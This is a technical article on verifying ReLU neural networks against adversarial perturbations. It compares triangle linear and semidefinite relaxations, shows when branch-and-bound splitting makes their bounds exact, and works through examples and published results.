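# When do repeatedly tightened convex relaxations give the exact worst-case value of a neural network?

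## The verification problem, its relaxations and the meaning of an exact value

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only a sample. The best-studied case is adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ almost invisibly from a correctly classified input but receive a wrong label. To certify an image classifier at one picture, a verifier has to show that changing each pixel by at most some small amount ε never changes the label. There are infinitely many such changes, so the verifier bounds the network's worst output over the whole set instead of checking each one.

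Computing that worst output is hard in general. Many verifiers therefore solve a convex relaxation, an easier optimisation problem whose answer is never less severe than the true worst case but is often too pessimistic. Splitting the problem into parts or adding constraints then tightens the answer step by step. Whether the answers ever reach the true worst case depends on the method.

### The worst case as a maximum

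A ReLU network alternates affine maps with a simple bend. Each layer takes a vector x, forms the pre-activations y = Wx + b from its weights W and biases b, and passes on z = ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), coordinate by coordinate. Write f(x) for the output of the last layer, one score per class, and 𝒳 for the set of allowed inputs, usually the box of all x that differ from a reference input x̄ by at most ε in every coordinate. Let c be the vector with a 1 in the place of some rival class, a −1 in the place of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Then cᵀf(x) is the rival's lead over the correct class, and the worst-case value is

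f* = max { cᵀf(x) : x ∈ 𝒳 }.

If f* ≤ 0, the rival never overtakes the correct class anywhere in 𝒳. A ten-class network needs nine such checks. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in this form and allows any polytope (a bounded region with flat faces) as the input set. The same form covers many properties besides robustness. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that extra layers can encode any combination of linear requirements joined by "and" and "or", so the sign of a single optimum determines whether the whole property holds.

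The bends make the maximisation NP-hard, as Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. Without them it would be a linear program, which solvers can handle at very large scale. A relaxation replaces the true set of network behaviours with a larger convex set and maximises over that. Its optimum, the relaxed bound f̂, can never lie below f*, so f̂ ≤ 0 certifies the property. If f̂ is positive, either the network is unsafe or the relaxation is loose, as *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020) points out. The difference f̂ − f* is the relaxation gap, and a relaxation is exact when the gap is zero.

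### The triangle relaxation

Take one neuron z = max(y, 0), and suppose that y ranges over the interval [l, u] as the input ranges over 𝒳. If l ≥ 0 the neuron simply passes y through, and if u ≤ 0 it always outputs zero. Either way it is linear on the set and needs no relaxing. The trouble comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u. The graph of such a neuron runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex set around this bent line is the triangle with those three points as corners, and its sides are the inequalities

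z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The triangle relaxation replaces each unstable neuron with these constraints, keeps the affine maps unchanged and maximises cᵀf(x) as a linear program. For a first-layer neuron with weight vector w and an input box of radius ε, the exact interval is the value at the centre plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Deeper layers need estimated intervals, and a wider interval gives a larger triangle. The upper side lies furthest above the true graph at y = 0, where the error is −lu/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the interval's width.

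A small example shows what goes wrong. The function max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square [0, 1]² is the same as the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its largest value is plainly 1. Here y = x₁ − x₂ runs over [−1, 1], so the upper side of the triangle is z ≤ (y + 1)/2. The output can then reach

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2,

which is 1.5 at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, report the same figure. At that corner y is 0 and the real neuron outputs 0, but the triangle admits z = 0.5, and this is the entire gap. Someone who needed to prove that the output stays below 1.2 would get no answer, although the statement is true with room to spare.

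The triangle relaxation can be exact. In a toy network that Bunel and colleagues use, with s = x₁ + x₂ and both inputs in [−2, 2], the task amounts to showing that ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) stays below 5. The upper sides of the two triangles are (s + 4)/2 and (−s + 4)/2. They add up to 4, which is also the true maximum, so the relaxation is exact before any tightening. Errors at single neurons affect the bound only through how the objective combines them.

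### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from another description of the same neuron. The equation z = max(y, 0) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z(z − y) = 0.

The product constraint forces z to be either 0 or y, and the two inequalities make z the larger of the two. The input box can also be written with quadratic constraints, since a coordinate x lies between l and u exactly when x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Verification now means maximising a linear function under linear and quadratic constraints, and nothing has been relaxed yet.

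The next step is to "lift" the problem into a matrix. Let x now be the vector of all inputs and hidden activations, and let X be a symmetric matrix whose entry in row i and column j stands for the product of the i-th and j-th variables. Every quadratic constraint becomes linear in x and X. For instance, z² = zy sets one entry of X equal to a weighted sum of others. All the difficulty now lies in the condition X = xxᵀ, which requires each entry of X to equal the product it stands for. Equivalently, the bordered matrix P, with first row (1, xᵀ) and remaining rows (x, X), must be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalue) and have rank one.

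Only the rank condition is non-convex. Dropping it leaves a convex semidefinite program, the semidefinite relaxation (SDP), which weakens the equation X − xxᵀ = 0 to the requirement that the matrix slack, X − xxᵀ, be positive semidefinite. Ma and Sojoudi trace the relaxation gap to the missing half of the equation, the requirement that X − xxᵀ have no positive eigenvalue. This half is non-convex, so it cannot simply be added back. When the slack is zero at the optimum, x describes a real run of the network and the bound is exact. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) investigates when that happens.

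Raghunathan and colleagues also give a geometric reading that makes the slack visible. A positive semidefinite P is a table of dot products, so each variable turns into a vector. Its projection on a fixed unit vector e is the variable's value, and the dot products between vectors are the entries of X. In the max example the box constraints confine the vectors of x₁ and x₂ to a ball of radius ½ centred at e/2. The neuron's constraints put the vector of z on the sphere whose diameter is the vector of y. The largest projection that z can have is then (y + |y|)/2, where |y| is the length of y's vector, and the quantity to maximise becomes

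(x₁ + x₂ + |y|)/2.

If all vectors point along e, the length |y| is the absolute difference of x₁ and x₂, and the formula is the usual one for the larger of two numbers. But the relaxation lets the two input vectors tilt away from e in opposite directions. At the optimum, x₁ and x₂ both equal 0.854, so y = 0, but the matrix assigns 0.5 to y². The bound is then (1 + √2)/2, about 1.21. This removes more than half of the triangle relaxation's error but is still too loose to prove that the output is below 1.2.

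Neither relaxation is always tighter. For a single neuron, the triangle relaxation is tighter. If y lies between −1 and 4, then at y = 0 the triangle allows z to reach 0.8, while the semidefinite constraints allow it to reach 1. When several neurons share inputs, the semidefinite relaxation tends to be tighter, because its matrix constrains their activations jointly, while the triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately. For networks with random weights, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the two bounds differ by a factor of the order of the square root of the dimension.

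### Value, tolerance and decision

The literature uses "exact" and "complete" to mean different things. Mao and colleagues call a method complete if it returns exact bounds in all cases. Bunel and colleagues call an algorithm complete if it can report every correct property. A convergence theorem usually guarantees a number within any chosen tolerance ε of f*. These goals are, respectively, to compute f* itself, to decide whether f* ≤ 0, and to approximate f* to within ε.

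Knowing f* settles the decision, but a loose bound is often enough. Bunel and colleagues state that verification does not require the exact optimum, which also gives the margin, the distance between f* and the threshold. Their algorithm can run as an optimiser, which stops when an upper and a lower bound on the optimum differ by less than ε. To answer a yes-or-no question, they instead start it with the threshold as the value to beat. Stated for maximisation, this lets the algorithm immediately discard every part of the problem whose upper bound is at most 0, however loose that bound is. In the max example, the triangle relaxation's bound of 1.5 proves that the output stays below 2, even though the relaxation gap is still 0.5.

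An approximate value of f* may not be enough to decide the verification question. If a method places f* between −0.004 and 0.006, the interval is only 0.01 wide, but the sign of f* is still unknown. Conversely, a procedure that can tell whether f* exceeds any given threshold can approximate f* as closely as needed by bisection, and ten such tests narrow an interval about a thousandfold.

If the upper bounds f̂₁ ≥ f̂₂ ≥ … converge to a negative f*, they prove the property after finitely many steps, because a bound is below 0 once its gap to f* is smaller than the margin |f*|. If f* is positive, the upper bounds all stay positive, and refuting the property requires an input with a positive output. Evaluating the network at well-chosen inputs gives lower bounds on f*, and if these also converge to f*, the search finds a counterexample in finite time.

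Both arguments fail when f* = 0, because no counterexample exists and the upper bounds may approach 0 without reaching it. A method whose gap after n steps is 1/n needs a hundred steps for a margin of 0.01 and ten thousand for a margin of 0.0001, and with zero margin it never finishes. A simple example is the claim that max(x₁, x₂) is at most 1 on the unit square, which is true with no margin. To prove it, a method must reduce the gap to exactly zero in finitely many steps. For this network, a single split along the line x₁ = x₂ is enough.

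A practical verifier may give up a little certainty to guarantee that it terminates. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) presents Charon, a verifier that alternates a gradient search for counterexamples with a sound over-approximation of the outputs, and splits the input region when neither settles the question. This procedure alone might never stop, because gradient search can miss a counterexample in regions of any size. A perfect search would fix this, but it would already be a complete verifier by itself. Charon therefore also stops when it finds an input at which the correct class leads by no more than a small δ. It then always terminates with either a proof or a near-counterexample, which the network may still classify correctly.

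The underlying notion comes from logic. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) requires a procedure only to report either that a formula has no solution or that the formula loosened by δ has one. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), by the same researchers, shows that numerical methods can settle bounded statements whose truth the loosening does not change, and that the others fall into a "grey area". If a network is safe by a margin greater than δ, no near-counterexample exists, so the procedure must end with a proof.

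### Splitting, cutting and convergence

There are two basic ways to tighten a relaxation. The first, splitting, divides 𝒳 into parts and solves a relaxation on each. The true maximum lies in one of the parts, so the largest of the partial bounds is a valid bound on f*. This bound is usually tighter than the original because each pre-activation covers a shorter interval on a smaller part, which makes each triangle thinner. Anderson and colleagues prove that splitting never makes the triangle bound worse for networks with one hidden layer. They also warn that a split may not improve the bound if it runs in a direction that hardly affects the objective.

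A cut tightens the relaxation without splitting the problem, by adding a constraint that every true input-output pair satisfies and some relaxed points violate. In the max example, z ≤ 1 − x₂ is a valid cut because x₁ never exceeds 1. It removes the false corner where z = 0.5 and bounds the output x₂ + z by 1, which is the exact maximum. Mao and colleagues obtain this inequality by relaxing the neuron over both of its inputs together. Splitting multiplies the number of problems but leaves each about as large as before, while cuts make a single problem larger, and finding useful cuts takes extra work.

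Splitting repeated until the bound suffices is called branch-and-bound. The algorithm keeps a list of parts with an upper bound for each, the largest of which is the overall bound. It picks the part responsible for that largest value, splits it, bounds the pieces and discards any part that can no longer contain the maximum. Two conditions ensure that the overall bound converges to f*:

- The parts shrink: along any endless chain of parts, each inside the one before, the diameter goes to zero.
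- The bound becomes exact on vanishing parts: for every ε > 0 there is a size below which the gap on any part is at most ε.

*Branch and Bound Methods*, lecture notes by Boyd, Ghosh and Magnani (2003), proves this for boxes. Adapted to a maximum, the argument runs as follows. After k steps the original box has been divided into about k boxes, so at least one of them has at most 1/k of the original volume. If the algorithm always halves a longest edge, no box becomes much more elongated than the first one, so a box of small volume is short in every direction. The parent of this small box had at most twice its volume, so for large enough k the parent's gap was already below ε. The algorithm split the parent because its bound was the overall bound, so at that step the overall bound was within ε of f*.

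The proof works for every positive ε but doesn't cover ε = 0, so it doesn't apply when the margin is zero. It also gives a worst-case count of steps. Shrinking a box inside the unit cube in m dimensions to a half-width of δ may take (1/δ)ᵐ splits, which is 10⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel image and δ = 0.1. Real runs can take far fewer. In a five-variable control theory problem that Boyd and colleagues use as an illustration, about a thousand iterations discarded 82% of the volume and brought the upper and lower bounds to within 0.0155 of each other. Another thousand reached an accuracy of 0.001.

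The triangle relaxation satisfies the second condition, provided the verifier recomputes l and u on every part, because the intervals shrink with the part and the error at each neuron is at most a quarter of its interval's width. Charon's termination proof relies on more quantitative versions of the same two conditions. Each split must reduce the region's diameter by at least a fixed factor, and the diameter of the over-approximated output set must stay below a constant times that of the input region.

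Besides the two conditions, the algorithm needs a rule for choosing which part to split. Otherwise it could refine one corner forever and neglect the part that keeps the overall bound high. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) uses a general theorem by Horst and Tuy that requires the algorithm to keep splitting whichever part currently has the worst bound, with only finitely many steps between such splits. Outside verification, *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization* (2026) likewise lists shrinking parts, continued refinement of the relevant ones and bounds that become tight.

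Without such conditions, bounds that never rise and never drop below f* still converge, but their limit may be greater than f*. For example, suppose the max network has a third input that its output ignores, and we split only along that input. Every part returns 1.5, so the bounds converge to 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Adding cuts can also leave the bound above f*. Mao and colleagues prove that even the tightest convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which already contains every linear cut on a single layer, leaves an arbitrarily large gap on some networks.

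## Splitting the linear relaxation where neurons switch

Splitting a box into ever smaller boxes brings the bound arbitrarily close to f*, but the bound may never reach it. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, finitely many linear programs return f* exactly if the splits follow the boundaries where neurons switch between zero and positive output. The conference paper *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proved this. The theorem numbers below come from the 2025 journal version by Anderson and colleagues, which adds a hardness result and larger experiments.

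The network computes z = ReLU(Wx) for inputs x in a polytope 𝒳, and the verifier maximises cᵀz. An extra input fixed at 1 supplies the biases, and c contains the output layer's weights. Each of the n neurons has its own row wᵢ of W and switches between inactive and active at the hyperplane wᵢᵀx = 0. On the unit square x₂ is never negative, so the max network's output can be written in this form as ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Only the second neuron is unstable.

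### Why a split bound is valid and never worse

Splitting is safe by Proposition 3. Some part contains an input at which the network attains f*, so the largest bound over the parts is at least f*. The argument holds at any depth and does not depend on ReLUs or linear programs.

Splitting also never makes the bound worse (Proposition 4). On a part, the pre-activation of a neuron covers an interval [l′, u′] inside the original [l, u]. The upper side of the new triangle joins the points of the ReLU's graph at l′ and u′. Both points lie on or below the upper side of the old triangle, so the segment between them does too. The two lower sides, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, do not change. The new triangle therefore lies inside the old one, so every point feasible for the linear program on a part was already feasible before the split, and the maximum cannot rise.

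Anderson and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer and remark that it also holds for deeper networks. The argument extends layer by layer if the verifier's method for estimating intervals in the deeper layers never returns a longer interval for a smaller set.

### Exactness with finitely many parts

Splitting 𝒳 along all n hyperplanes at once gives 2ⁿ parts, some of which may be empty. Each part corresponds to a sign pattern that records whether wᵢᵀx is negative for each neuron i. According to Proposition 5, the linear relaxation with this partition is exact.

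On each part, every neuron is either on or off. If a neuron is on, its interval starts at l = 0, so the upper side of the triangle, z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), becomes z ≤ y. Together with z ≥ y, this gives z = y. If the neuron is off, its interval ends at u = 0, so the upper side becomes z ≤ 0, which together with z ≥ 0 gives z = 0. In both cases the relaxation matches the ReLU exactly, so the linear program on each part maximises the network's true output there, and its optimum cannot exceed f*. By Proposition 3, the largest of these optima is at least f*, so it equals f*.

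A property that holds with no margin therefore poses no difficulty: the largest of the linear programs' optima is exactly 0, which proves it.

The number 2ⁿ overstates the work in two ways. Stable neurons need no split, so the exponent is only the number of unstable neurons. And when the input has few dimensions, most sign patterns never occur. For example, ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, far fewer than 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With hundreds of pixels this second reduction usually disappears, and fifty unstable neurons allow about 10¹⁵ parts. That is too many to enumerate, but far fewer than the 10⁷⁸⁴ splits that the general worst-case count allowed for a 784-pixel image. The exponent now depends on the number of unstable neurons rather than the number of pixels, and the count doesn't grow as the required accuracy increases.

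### The max network, split two ways

On the unit square, the triangle relaxation of the max network gives a maximum of 1.5 instead of 1. The network's unstable neuron switches on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ and the network outputs x₁, which has maximum 1. On the other side, the neuron outputs 0 and the network outputs x₂, which also has maximum 1. Solving one linear program on each side therefore gives the exact maximum.

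Suppose that the verifier uses a grid of squares with side h instead. A square that the diagonal does not pass through contains no switch, so the relaxation is exact there and returns at most 1. On the square in the top right corner, where both inputs run from 1 − h to 1, the difference x₁ − x₂ covers [−h, h]. The upper side of the triangle is then z ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + h)/2, and the output can reach

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + h)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + h)/2,

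which is 1 + h/2 at the corner. The grid therefore proves that the output is at most 1.1 once h ≤ 0.2, and it never proves that the output is at most 1. Other boxes would not help. A rectangle at that corner with sides a and b gives the bound 1 + ab/(a + b), which exceeds 1 however small the sides are.

A verifier that splits only the part with the worst bound does much better than the uniform grid. It quarters the corner square, then quarters the new corner square, and so on. Each round adds three squares and halves the error.

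| Split of the unit square | Parts | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 |
| Grid, h = 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Grid, h = 0.2 | 25 | 1.1 |
| Grid, h = 0.002 | 250,000 | 1.001 |
| Corner square quartered nine times | 28 | 1.001 |
| Diagonal x₁ = x₂ | 2 | 1 |

The location of the splits can matter more than their number. On a related point, Anderson and colleagues (2020) criticize earlier partitioning methods for allowing only box-shaped parts, which made the bounds looser than necessary.

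### What changes with several layers

In a deeper network, only the first layer's neurons switch at hyperplanes in the input space. A second-layer neuron receives a piecewise linear function of x, so the surface where it switches bends wherever it crosses a first-layer hyperplane. But within each part of the first-layer split, the first layer is affine, so the surface is flat. Splitting layer by layer therefore gives one part for each on-off pattern of the whole network. The linear program is exact on each part, and there are at most 2ᴺ parts, where N is the number of unstable neurons in all layers.

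Splitting only on the first layer is not always enough to make the bound exact. If we add a layer in front of the max network that passes both inputs through unchanged, none of the new layer's neurons is unstable on the unit square. There is then nothing to split in that layer, and the bound stays at 1.5.

In practice, a verifier can add yᵢ ≥ 0 or yᵢ ≤ 0 as a constraint on the linear program's variable for the pre-activation, without computing the bent surfaces. While earlier neurons remain relaxed, this variable can differ from the pre-activation the network would compute at x, so the constraint may not confine x to the intended part. The bound is still valid, because every actual run of the network satisfies one of the two constraints, but it may not be exact. It is guaranteed to be exact once every neuron's sign is fixed, because then only actual runs satisfy all the constraints.

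### Choosing a few good splits

When a network has more than a few dozen unstable neurons, a verifier can make only some of the splits in practice and needs a way to choose them. Anderson and colleagues derive an upper bound on the relaxation gap and choose the split that lowers this bound the most.

The bound has a short derivation. Suppose the linear program attains its optimum f̂ at an input x̃ with activations z̃. The network's true output at x̃ is at most f*, so the gap is at most the sum over all neurons of

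cᵢ(z̃ᵢ − ReLU(wᵢᵀx̃)).

The triangle never allows z̃ᵢ below the true activation, so a neuron with cᵢ ≤ 0 adds nothing positive. A neuron with cᵢ > 0 adds at most cᵢtᵢ, where tᵢ = −uᵢlᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ) is the greatest height of the triangle above the ReLU's graph. Hence

f̂ − f* ≤ Σ cᵢtᵢ, summed over the neurons with cᵢ > 0.

The conference paper proves this inequality assuming that the relaxed and true problems share an optimal input. The derivation above does not need this assumption because it compares the two outputs at the input that is optimal for the relaxed problem.

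Splitting along wᵢᵀx = 0 makes tᵢ zero on both halves and lengthens no other interval. The bound on the gap therefore falls by at least cᵢtᵢ, so by this measure the best neuron to split is the one with the largest cᵢtᵢ. Finding it takes one pass over the neurons, and each half adds one linear constraint to the program. A verifier limited to 2ᵏ parts can split on the k neurons with the largest cᵢtᵢ, or it can repeatedly split the part with the worst bound, choosing the neuron by the same rule.

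The journal version derives its rule differently. Theorem 6 drops the shared-optimum assumption and uses the diameter d of 𝒳 in the term min{‖wᵢ‖d, uᵢ}, with the norm of wᵢ chosen to match the one that measures d. But Anderson and colleagues also assume that lᵢ and uᵢ are the true extremes of the pre-activation. In that case ‖wᵢ‖d is at least uᵢ − lᵢ, which is at least uᵢ, so the minimum always equals uᵢ. The bound in Theorem 6 then reduces to Σ |cᵢ|uᵢ, and the selection rule of Theorem 8 gives every neuron a score of zero. The experiments use a simplified score, which Anderson and colleagues justify by saying that d tends to be small in practice. Up to its sign, this score is cᵢtᵢ, the rule from the conference paper, and the derivation above supports it directly.

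The inequality also gives a rate of convergence. The height tᵢ is at most a quarter of the interval's width, and the width is at most ‖wᵢ‖ times the diameter of the part. The gap on a part therefore shrinks at least in proportion to its diameter, as it did for the grid of squares. The conference paper states the same conclusion, but its proof relies on an input at which all pre-activations reach their lower limits together. Such an input may not exist, because s and −s can reach their lower limits together only if s is constant.

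### When a split gains nothing

The rule minimises a guaranteed upper limit on the gap, which can be far above the actual gap. For the max network the two are equal, since the unstable neuron has c = 1 and t = 0.5, which gives a limit of 0.5, and the actual gap is also 0.5. For the toy network ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) with s between −4 and 4, both triangles have height 2, so the limit is 4. But the relaxation is already exact there, so the actual gap is 0 and no split can improve the bound.

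Splitting on a neuron with cᵢ ≤ 0 can also waste effort. The maximisation already pushes such a neuron down to its true output, so replacing its triangle with the exact graph doesn't change the bound. The split can still help indirectly if it shortens the intervals of other neurons. Otherwise, the verifier solves two linear programs and gets the same bound as before.

Anderson and colleagues observed this in their conference paper, using a one-layer network trained on the Iris data, a set of flower measurements. The network had four inputs, three outputs and a test accuracy of 97%. Around each of ten inputs, they computed the unsplit bound and three split bounds, one for each row of W. Splitting along the row that the rule ranked highest certified all ten inputs. Splitting along either of the other rows certified none, and splitting along the lowest-ranked row gave the same bound as not splitting.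 The unsplit program took 0.26 seconds on average, and the two split programs together took 0.48 seconds.

If the objective is a rival class's score minus the correct class's score, the perfect result is easy to explain. The three outputs are themselves the ReLU neurons, so only the rival's neuron has a positive weight in c. The sum in the error bound therefore has a single term, and one split along the right row removes it. The experiment illustrates how much the choice of row matters, but it provides little evidence about networks in which many neurons contribute to the error. With an added layer of five neurons, the preferred split still gave the best of the convex bounds, though no theorem supports that result.

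The journal version offers a heuristic for deep networks. The score depends on a weight vector c, but a neuron deep inside the network has no obvious weight in the final objective. Anderson and colleagues run the network on the unperturbed input and treat each hidden layer as if it were the output. The most active neuron stands in for the correct class and the second most active for the rival, which gives a substitute for c with one entry of 1 and one of −1. Because only the positive entry counts, at most one neuron per layer gets a nonzero score. The rule therefore takes very little computation, but it ignores how a neuron's error travels through the later layers. Anderson and colleagues call deriving a worst-case optimal rule for deep networks an open problem.

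### Why the best coarse split is hard to find

Sorting the scores minimises the guarantee, but minimising the bound f̂ itself is NP-hard, as Anderson and colleagues prove in Proposition 10. Given a network and a number k, the task is to choose k first-layer neurons so that splitting along their hyperplanes, into up to 2ᵏ parts, gives the lowest possible bound.

The proof starts from Min-K-Union, the NP-hard problem of finding K sets among n given sets whose union has the fewest elements. It turns the sets into a network with three ReLU layers. The first layer has one neuron for each set. The second has one neuron for each element, which adds up the outputs of the first-layer neurons whose sets contain that element. The third layer copies the second, and the objective is the sum of its outputs. The verifier may split on n − K of the first-layer neurons, which leaves K relaxed.

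A relaxed first-layer neuron can output slightly more than the real one. This excess reaches every element of the neuron's set. The intervals in the later layers cap it so that each affected element raises the final bound by exactly 1/16, no matter how many relaxed neurons reach it. The bound after splitting is therefore a constant plus 1/16 times the size of the union of the sets belonging to the K unsplit neurons, so finding the best neurons to split also means finding the K sets with the smallest union.

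For example, with the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and K = 2, leaving the first two neurons relaxed adds 3/16, because their sets share an element. Leaving either of them relaxed along with the third adds 5/16, so the verifier should split on the third neuron. With hundreds of sets, overlaps make the search hard, and a score that rates neurons one at a time cannot take these overlaps into account.

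The result shows that it is hard to choose a set of neurons to split. This is narrower than the article's introduction suggests when it describes the hard problem as finding "the branching neuron" that minimises the error. A single best neuron is easy to find by solving two linear programs for each of the n candidates. The construction also gives the first-layer neurons wider intervals than they actually cover. With tight intervals, the triangle would allow no excess at the input where the construction needs it, so the proof leaves open whether the problem stays hard for a verifier that computes its intervals exactly. Even so, there is little reason to expect a fast general method for planning many splits at once, and practical verifiers choose them one after another.

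### The journal experiments

Anderson and colleagues test the simplified score inside a branch-and-bound loop. They use networks with one hidden layer, trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data (measurements of cell nuclei labelled benign or malignant), MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The baseline is filtered smart branching, which quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the objective. This rule is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international verification competitions of 2021, 2022 and 2023.

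On 15 test inputs per dataset, the new score certified more inputs than filtered smart branching. The advantage was about 10% on the Wisconsin data and about 20% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The article shows the certified percentages only in plots and does not state the widths of the hidden layers.

The samples are small: one input out of 15 is almost 7 percentage points, so if the advantages are percentage points, 20% means three inputs and 10% means one or two. The results fit the theory, which covers this type of network, but they are too few to rank the two rules in general. Without the widths, it is also hard to tell how far the networks were from being small enough to enumerate every sign pattern. The same article reports higher certified percentages for its semidefinite method, and only comparable performance to earlier rules on large, deep networks.

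The branch-and-bound pseudocode for the article's experiments can also certify a set without proving that all of it is safe. Each round splits the current set in two, bounds both halves and continues with the half that has the larger bound. The loop reports success if both halves of the latest split have bounds of at most 0. Unlike ordinary branch-and-bound, it keeps no record of the halves it set aside. Suppose the first split gives bounds of 0.5 and 0.3. The loop continues with the first half, and if splitting that half gives −0.1 and −0.2, it reports the whole set as certified, although the half with the bound of 0.3 might still contain an adversarial example. The pseudocode may simplify what the researchers ran, but if it doesn't, some of the inputs counted as certified may lack a proof. The exactness theorem is unaffected, since it takes the maximum over all parts.

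## Splitting the input box for the semidefinite relaxation

The semidefinite relaxation that Anderson and colleagues split has no triangle constraints, so splitting where neurons switch does not by itself remove its error. The error comes from the matrix slack, which a verifier can shrink by cutting the input box into smaller boxes. The bounds then converge to f* but may never reach it, whereas the linear relaxation becomes exact after finitely many splits. For some problems the semidefinite relaxation is exact before any splitting.

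### Vectors on a single line

In Raghunathan and colleagues' geometric interpretation, the matrix slack is zero exactly when the vectors of all inputs and activations lie on the line through the fixed unit vector e. This condition is called collinearity, and Richard Zhang's *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* builds on it.

A lemma in the paper shows that only the input vectors need to be checked for collinearity with e. Suppose they are all collinear with e, so that a neuron's pre-activation vector is αe for some number α. The ReLU constraints require the activation vector z to satisfy z·e ≥ 0, z·e ≥ α and z·z ≤ α(z·e). If α is negative, the last inequality forces z to be zero. Otherwise z·z ≤ α(z·e) ≤ (z·e)², and since no vector is shorter than its projection, z lies on the line through e and equals αe. In both cases the neuron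 outputs ReLU(α), as it does in the real network. The same argument then applies to the next layer.

Zhang calls a relaxation tight only if it has a single optimal matrix and that matrix has rank one. The matrix must be unique because, when several are optimal, an interior-point solver converges to one with the highest rank, from which it is hard to recover an adversarial input. A certificate needs only the bound, which equals f* if any optimal matrix has rank one, even if the solver returns a different one. For example, the maximum of −ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] is 0, and the relaxation also gives 0. Every x ≤ 0 in the interval attains this maximum, so the relaxation is not tight in Zhang's sense, although its bound is exact.

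### What Zhang proved for one layer and for several

Zhang's theorems concern the problem of finding the input closest to a reference x̂ among those whose outputs lie within a distance ρ of a target ẑ. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the distance from x̂ to that input. This problem differs from maximising cᵀf(x) over a box.

For one neuron, the input vectors that can produce an acceptable output fill a region bounded by a hyperboloid whose axis is the line through e. The relaxation finds the point in this region closest to x̂e. If that point lies on the axis, the vectors are collinear and the relaxation is exact. If x̂e is too far away, the closest point is on the side of the hyperboloid instead, and the relaxation underestimates the distance.

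When x̂ = −1, ẑ = 1 and ρ is below 1, the closest acceptable input is 1 − ρ, at a distance of 2 − ρ. The relaxation gives this distance when ρ is below ½ and a smaller value when ρ is between ½ and 1. At ρ = 0.8, for instance, the true distance is 1.2 and the relaxation gives 1.04.

For a hidden layer z = ReLU(Wx), Zhang proves exactness in two cases. In one, the reference input already produces an acceptable output, so the distance is zero. The other requires every target activation to be positive, ρ to be small compared with the smallest of them, and Wx̂ to be close enough to ẑ. The limits depend on

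κ = ‖W‖² ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞,

which is at least 1 and grows when the rows of W are nearly dependent. Even for κ = 1, ρ must be below a quarter of the smallest target activation.

These conditions are strong enough to make the original problem convex. If ρ is smaller than every target activation, all neurons are on at every acceptable output, so the network is linear over the inputs that produce those outputs. The theorem therefore does not show that the relaxation can determine which neurons are on, the step that makes verification hard.

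With more layers, the relaxation is usually loose. Zhang illustrates this with ReLU(ReLU(x)), which is the same function as ReLU(x) but has a weaker relaxation because a hyperboloid replaces the ball around the target. In the example above with ρ = 0.4, the one-layer relaxation gives the exact distance of 1.6. Zhang's formulas for two layers give only 1.43, and with this reference and target their values are below the exact distance for every ρ between 0 and 1. Zhang proves exactness for several layers only when the distance is zero.

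The experiments show the same contrast. On a convolutional network trained on MNIST, Zhang reports rank-one solutions in every case for the first layer alone and in none for two or more layers. The solver was a local method that can miss a rank-one solution, although in Zhang's experience it found one whenever the relaxation was tight. Each instance took 15 to 60 minutes.

Later papers describe these results differently. Anderson and colleagues cite them as conditions under which their relaxation has a rank-one solution. Because splitting improved their bounds, they conclude that practical networks may not meet the conditions. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe Zhang's problem as unrelated to safety verification. Zhang's paper supports this second reading. Its theorems cover a target ball of limited radius.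 Requiring only that another class outscore the correct one corresponds to a ball of infinite radius, and Zhang finds the relaxation generally loose for that problem. A single hidden layer also doesn't guarantee exactness for the maximum over a box, because the max network has one hidden layer and its semidefinite bound is 1.21 instead of 1.

### Exactness conditions for the verification problem

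Azuma and colleagues study the maximum itself. They analyze DeepSDP, a verifier that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. It solves the dual of the semidefinite relaxation, which has the same optimal value under mild technical conditions.

For a single neuron whose pre-activation y ranges over [l, u], they prove exactness if the midpoint of the interval is not negative. The geometry gives a short proof for the maximum. The largest activation that the relaxation allows is (y + |y|)/2, where |y| is the length of y's vector, and the interval constraint is

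|y|² ≤ (l + u)y − lu.

If l + u ≥ 0, both y and the limit on |y| are largest at y = u. The limit there is u, so the relaxed maximum equals the true maximum, u.

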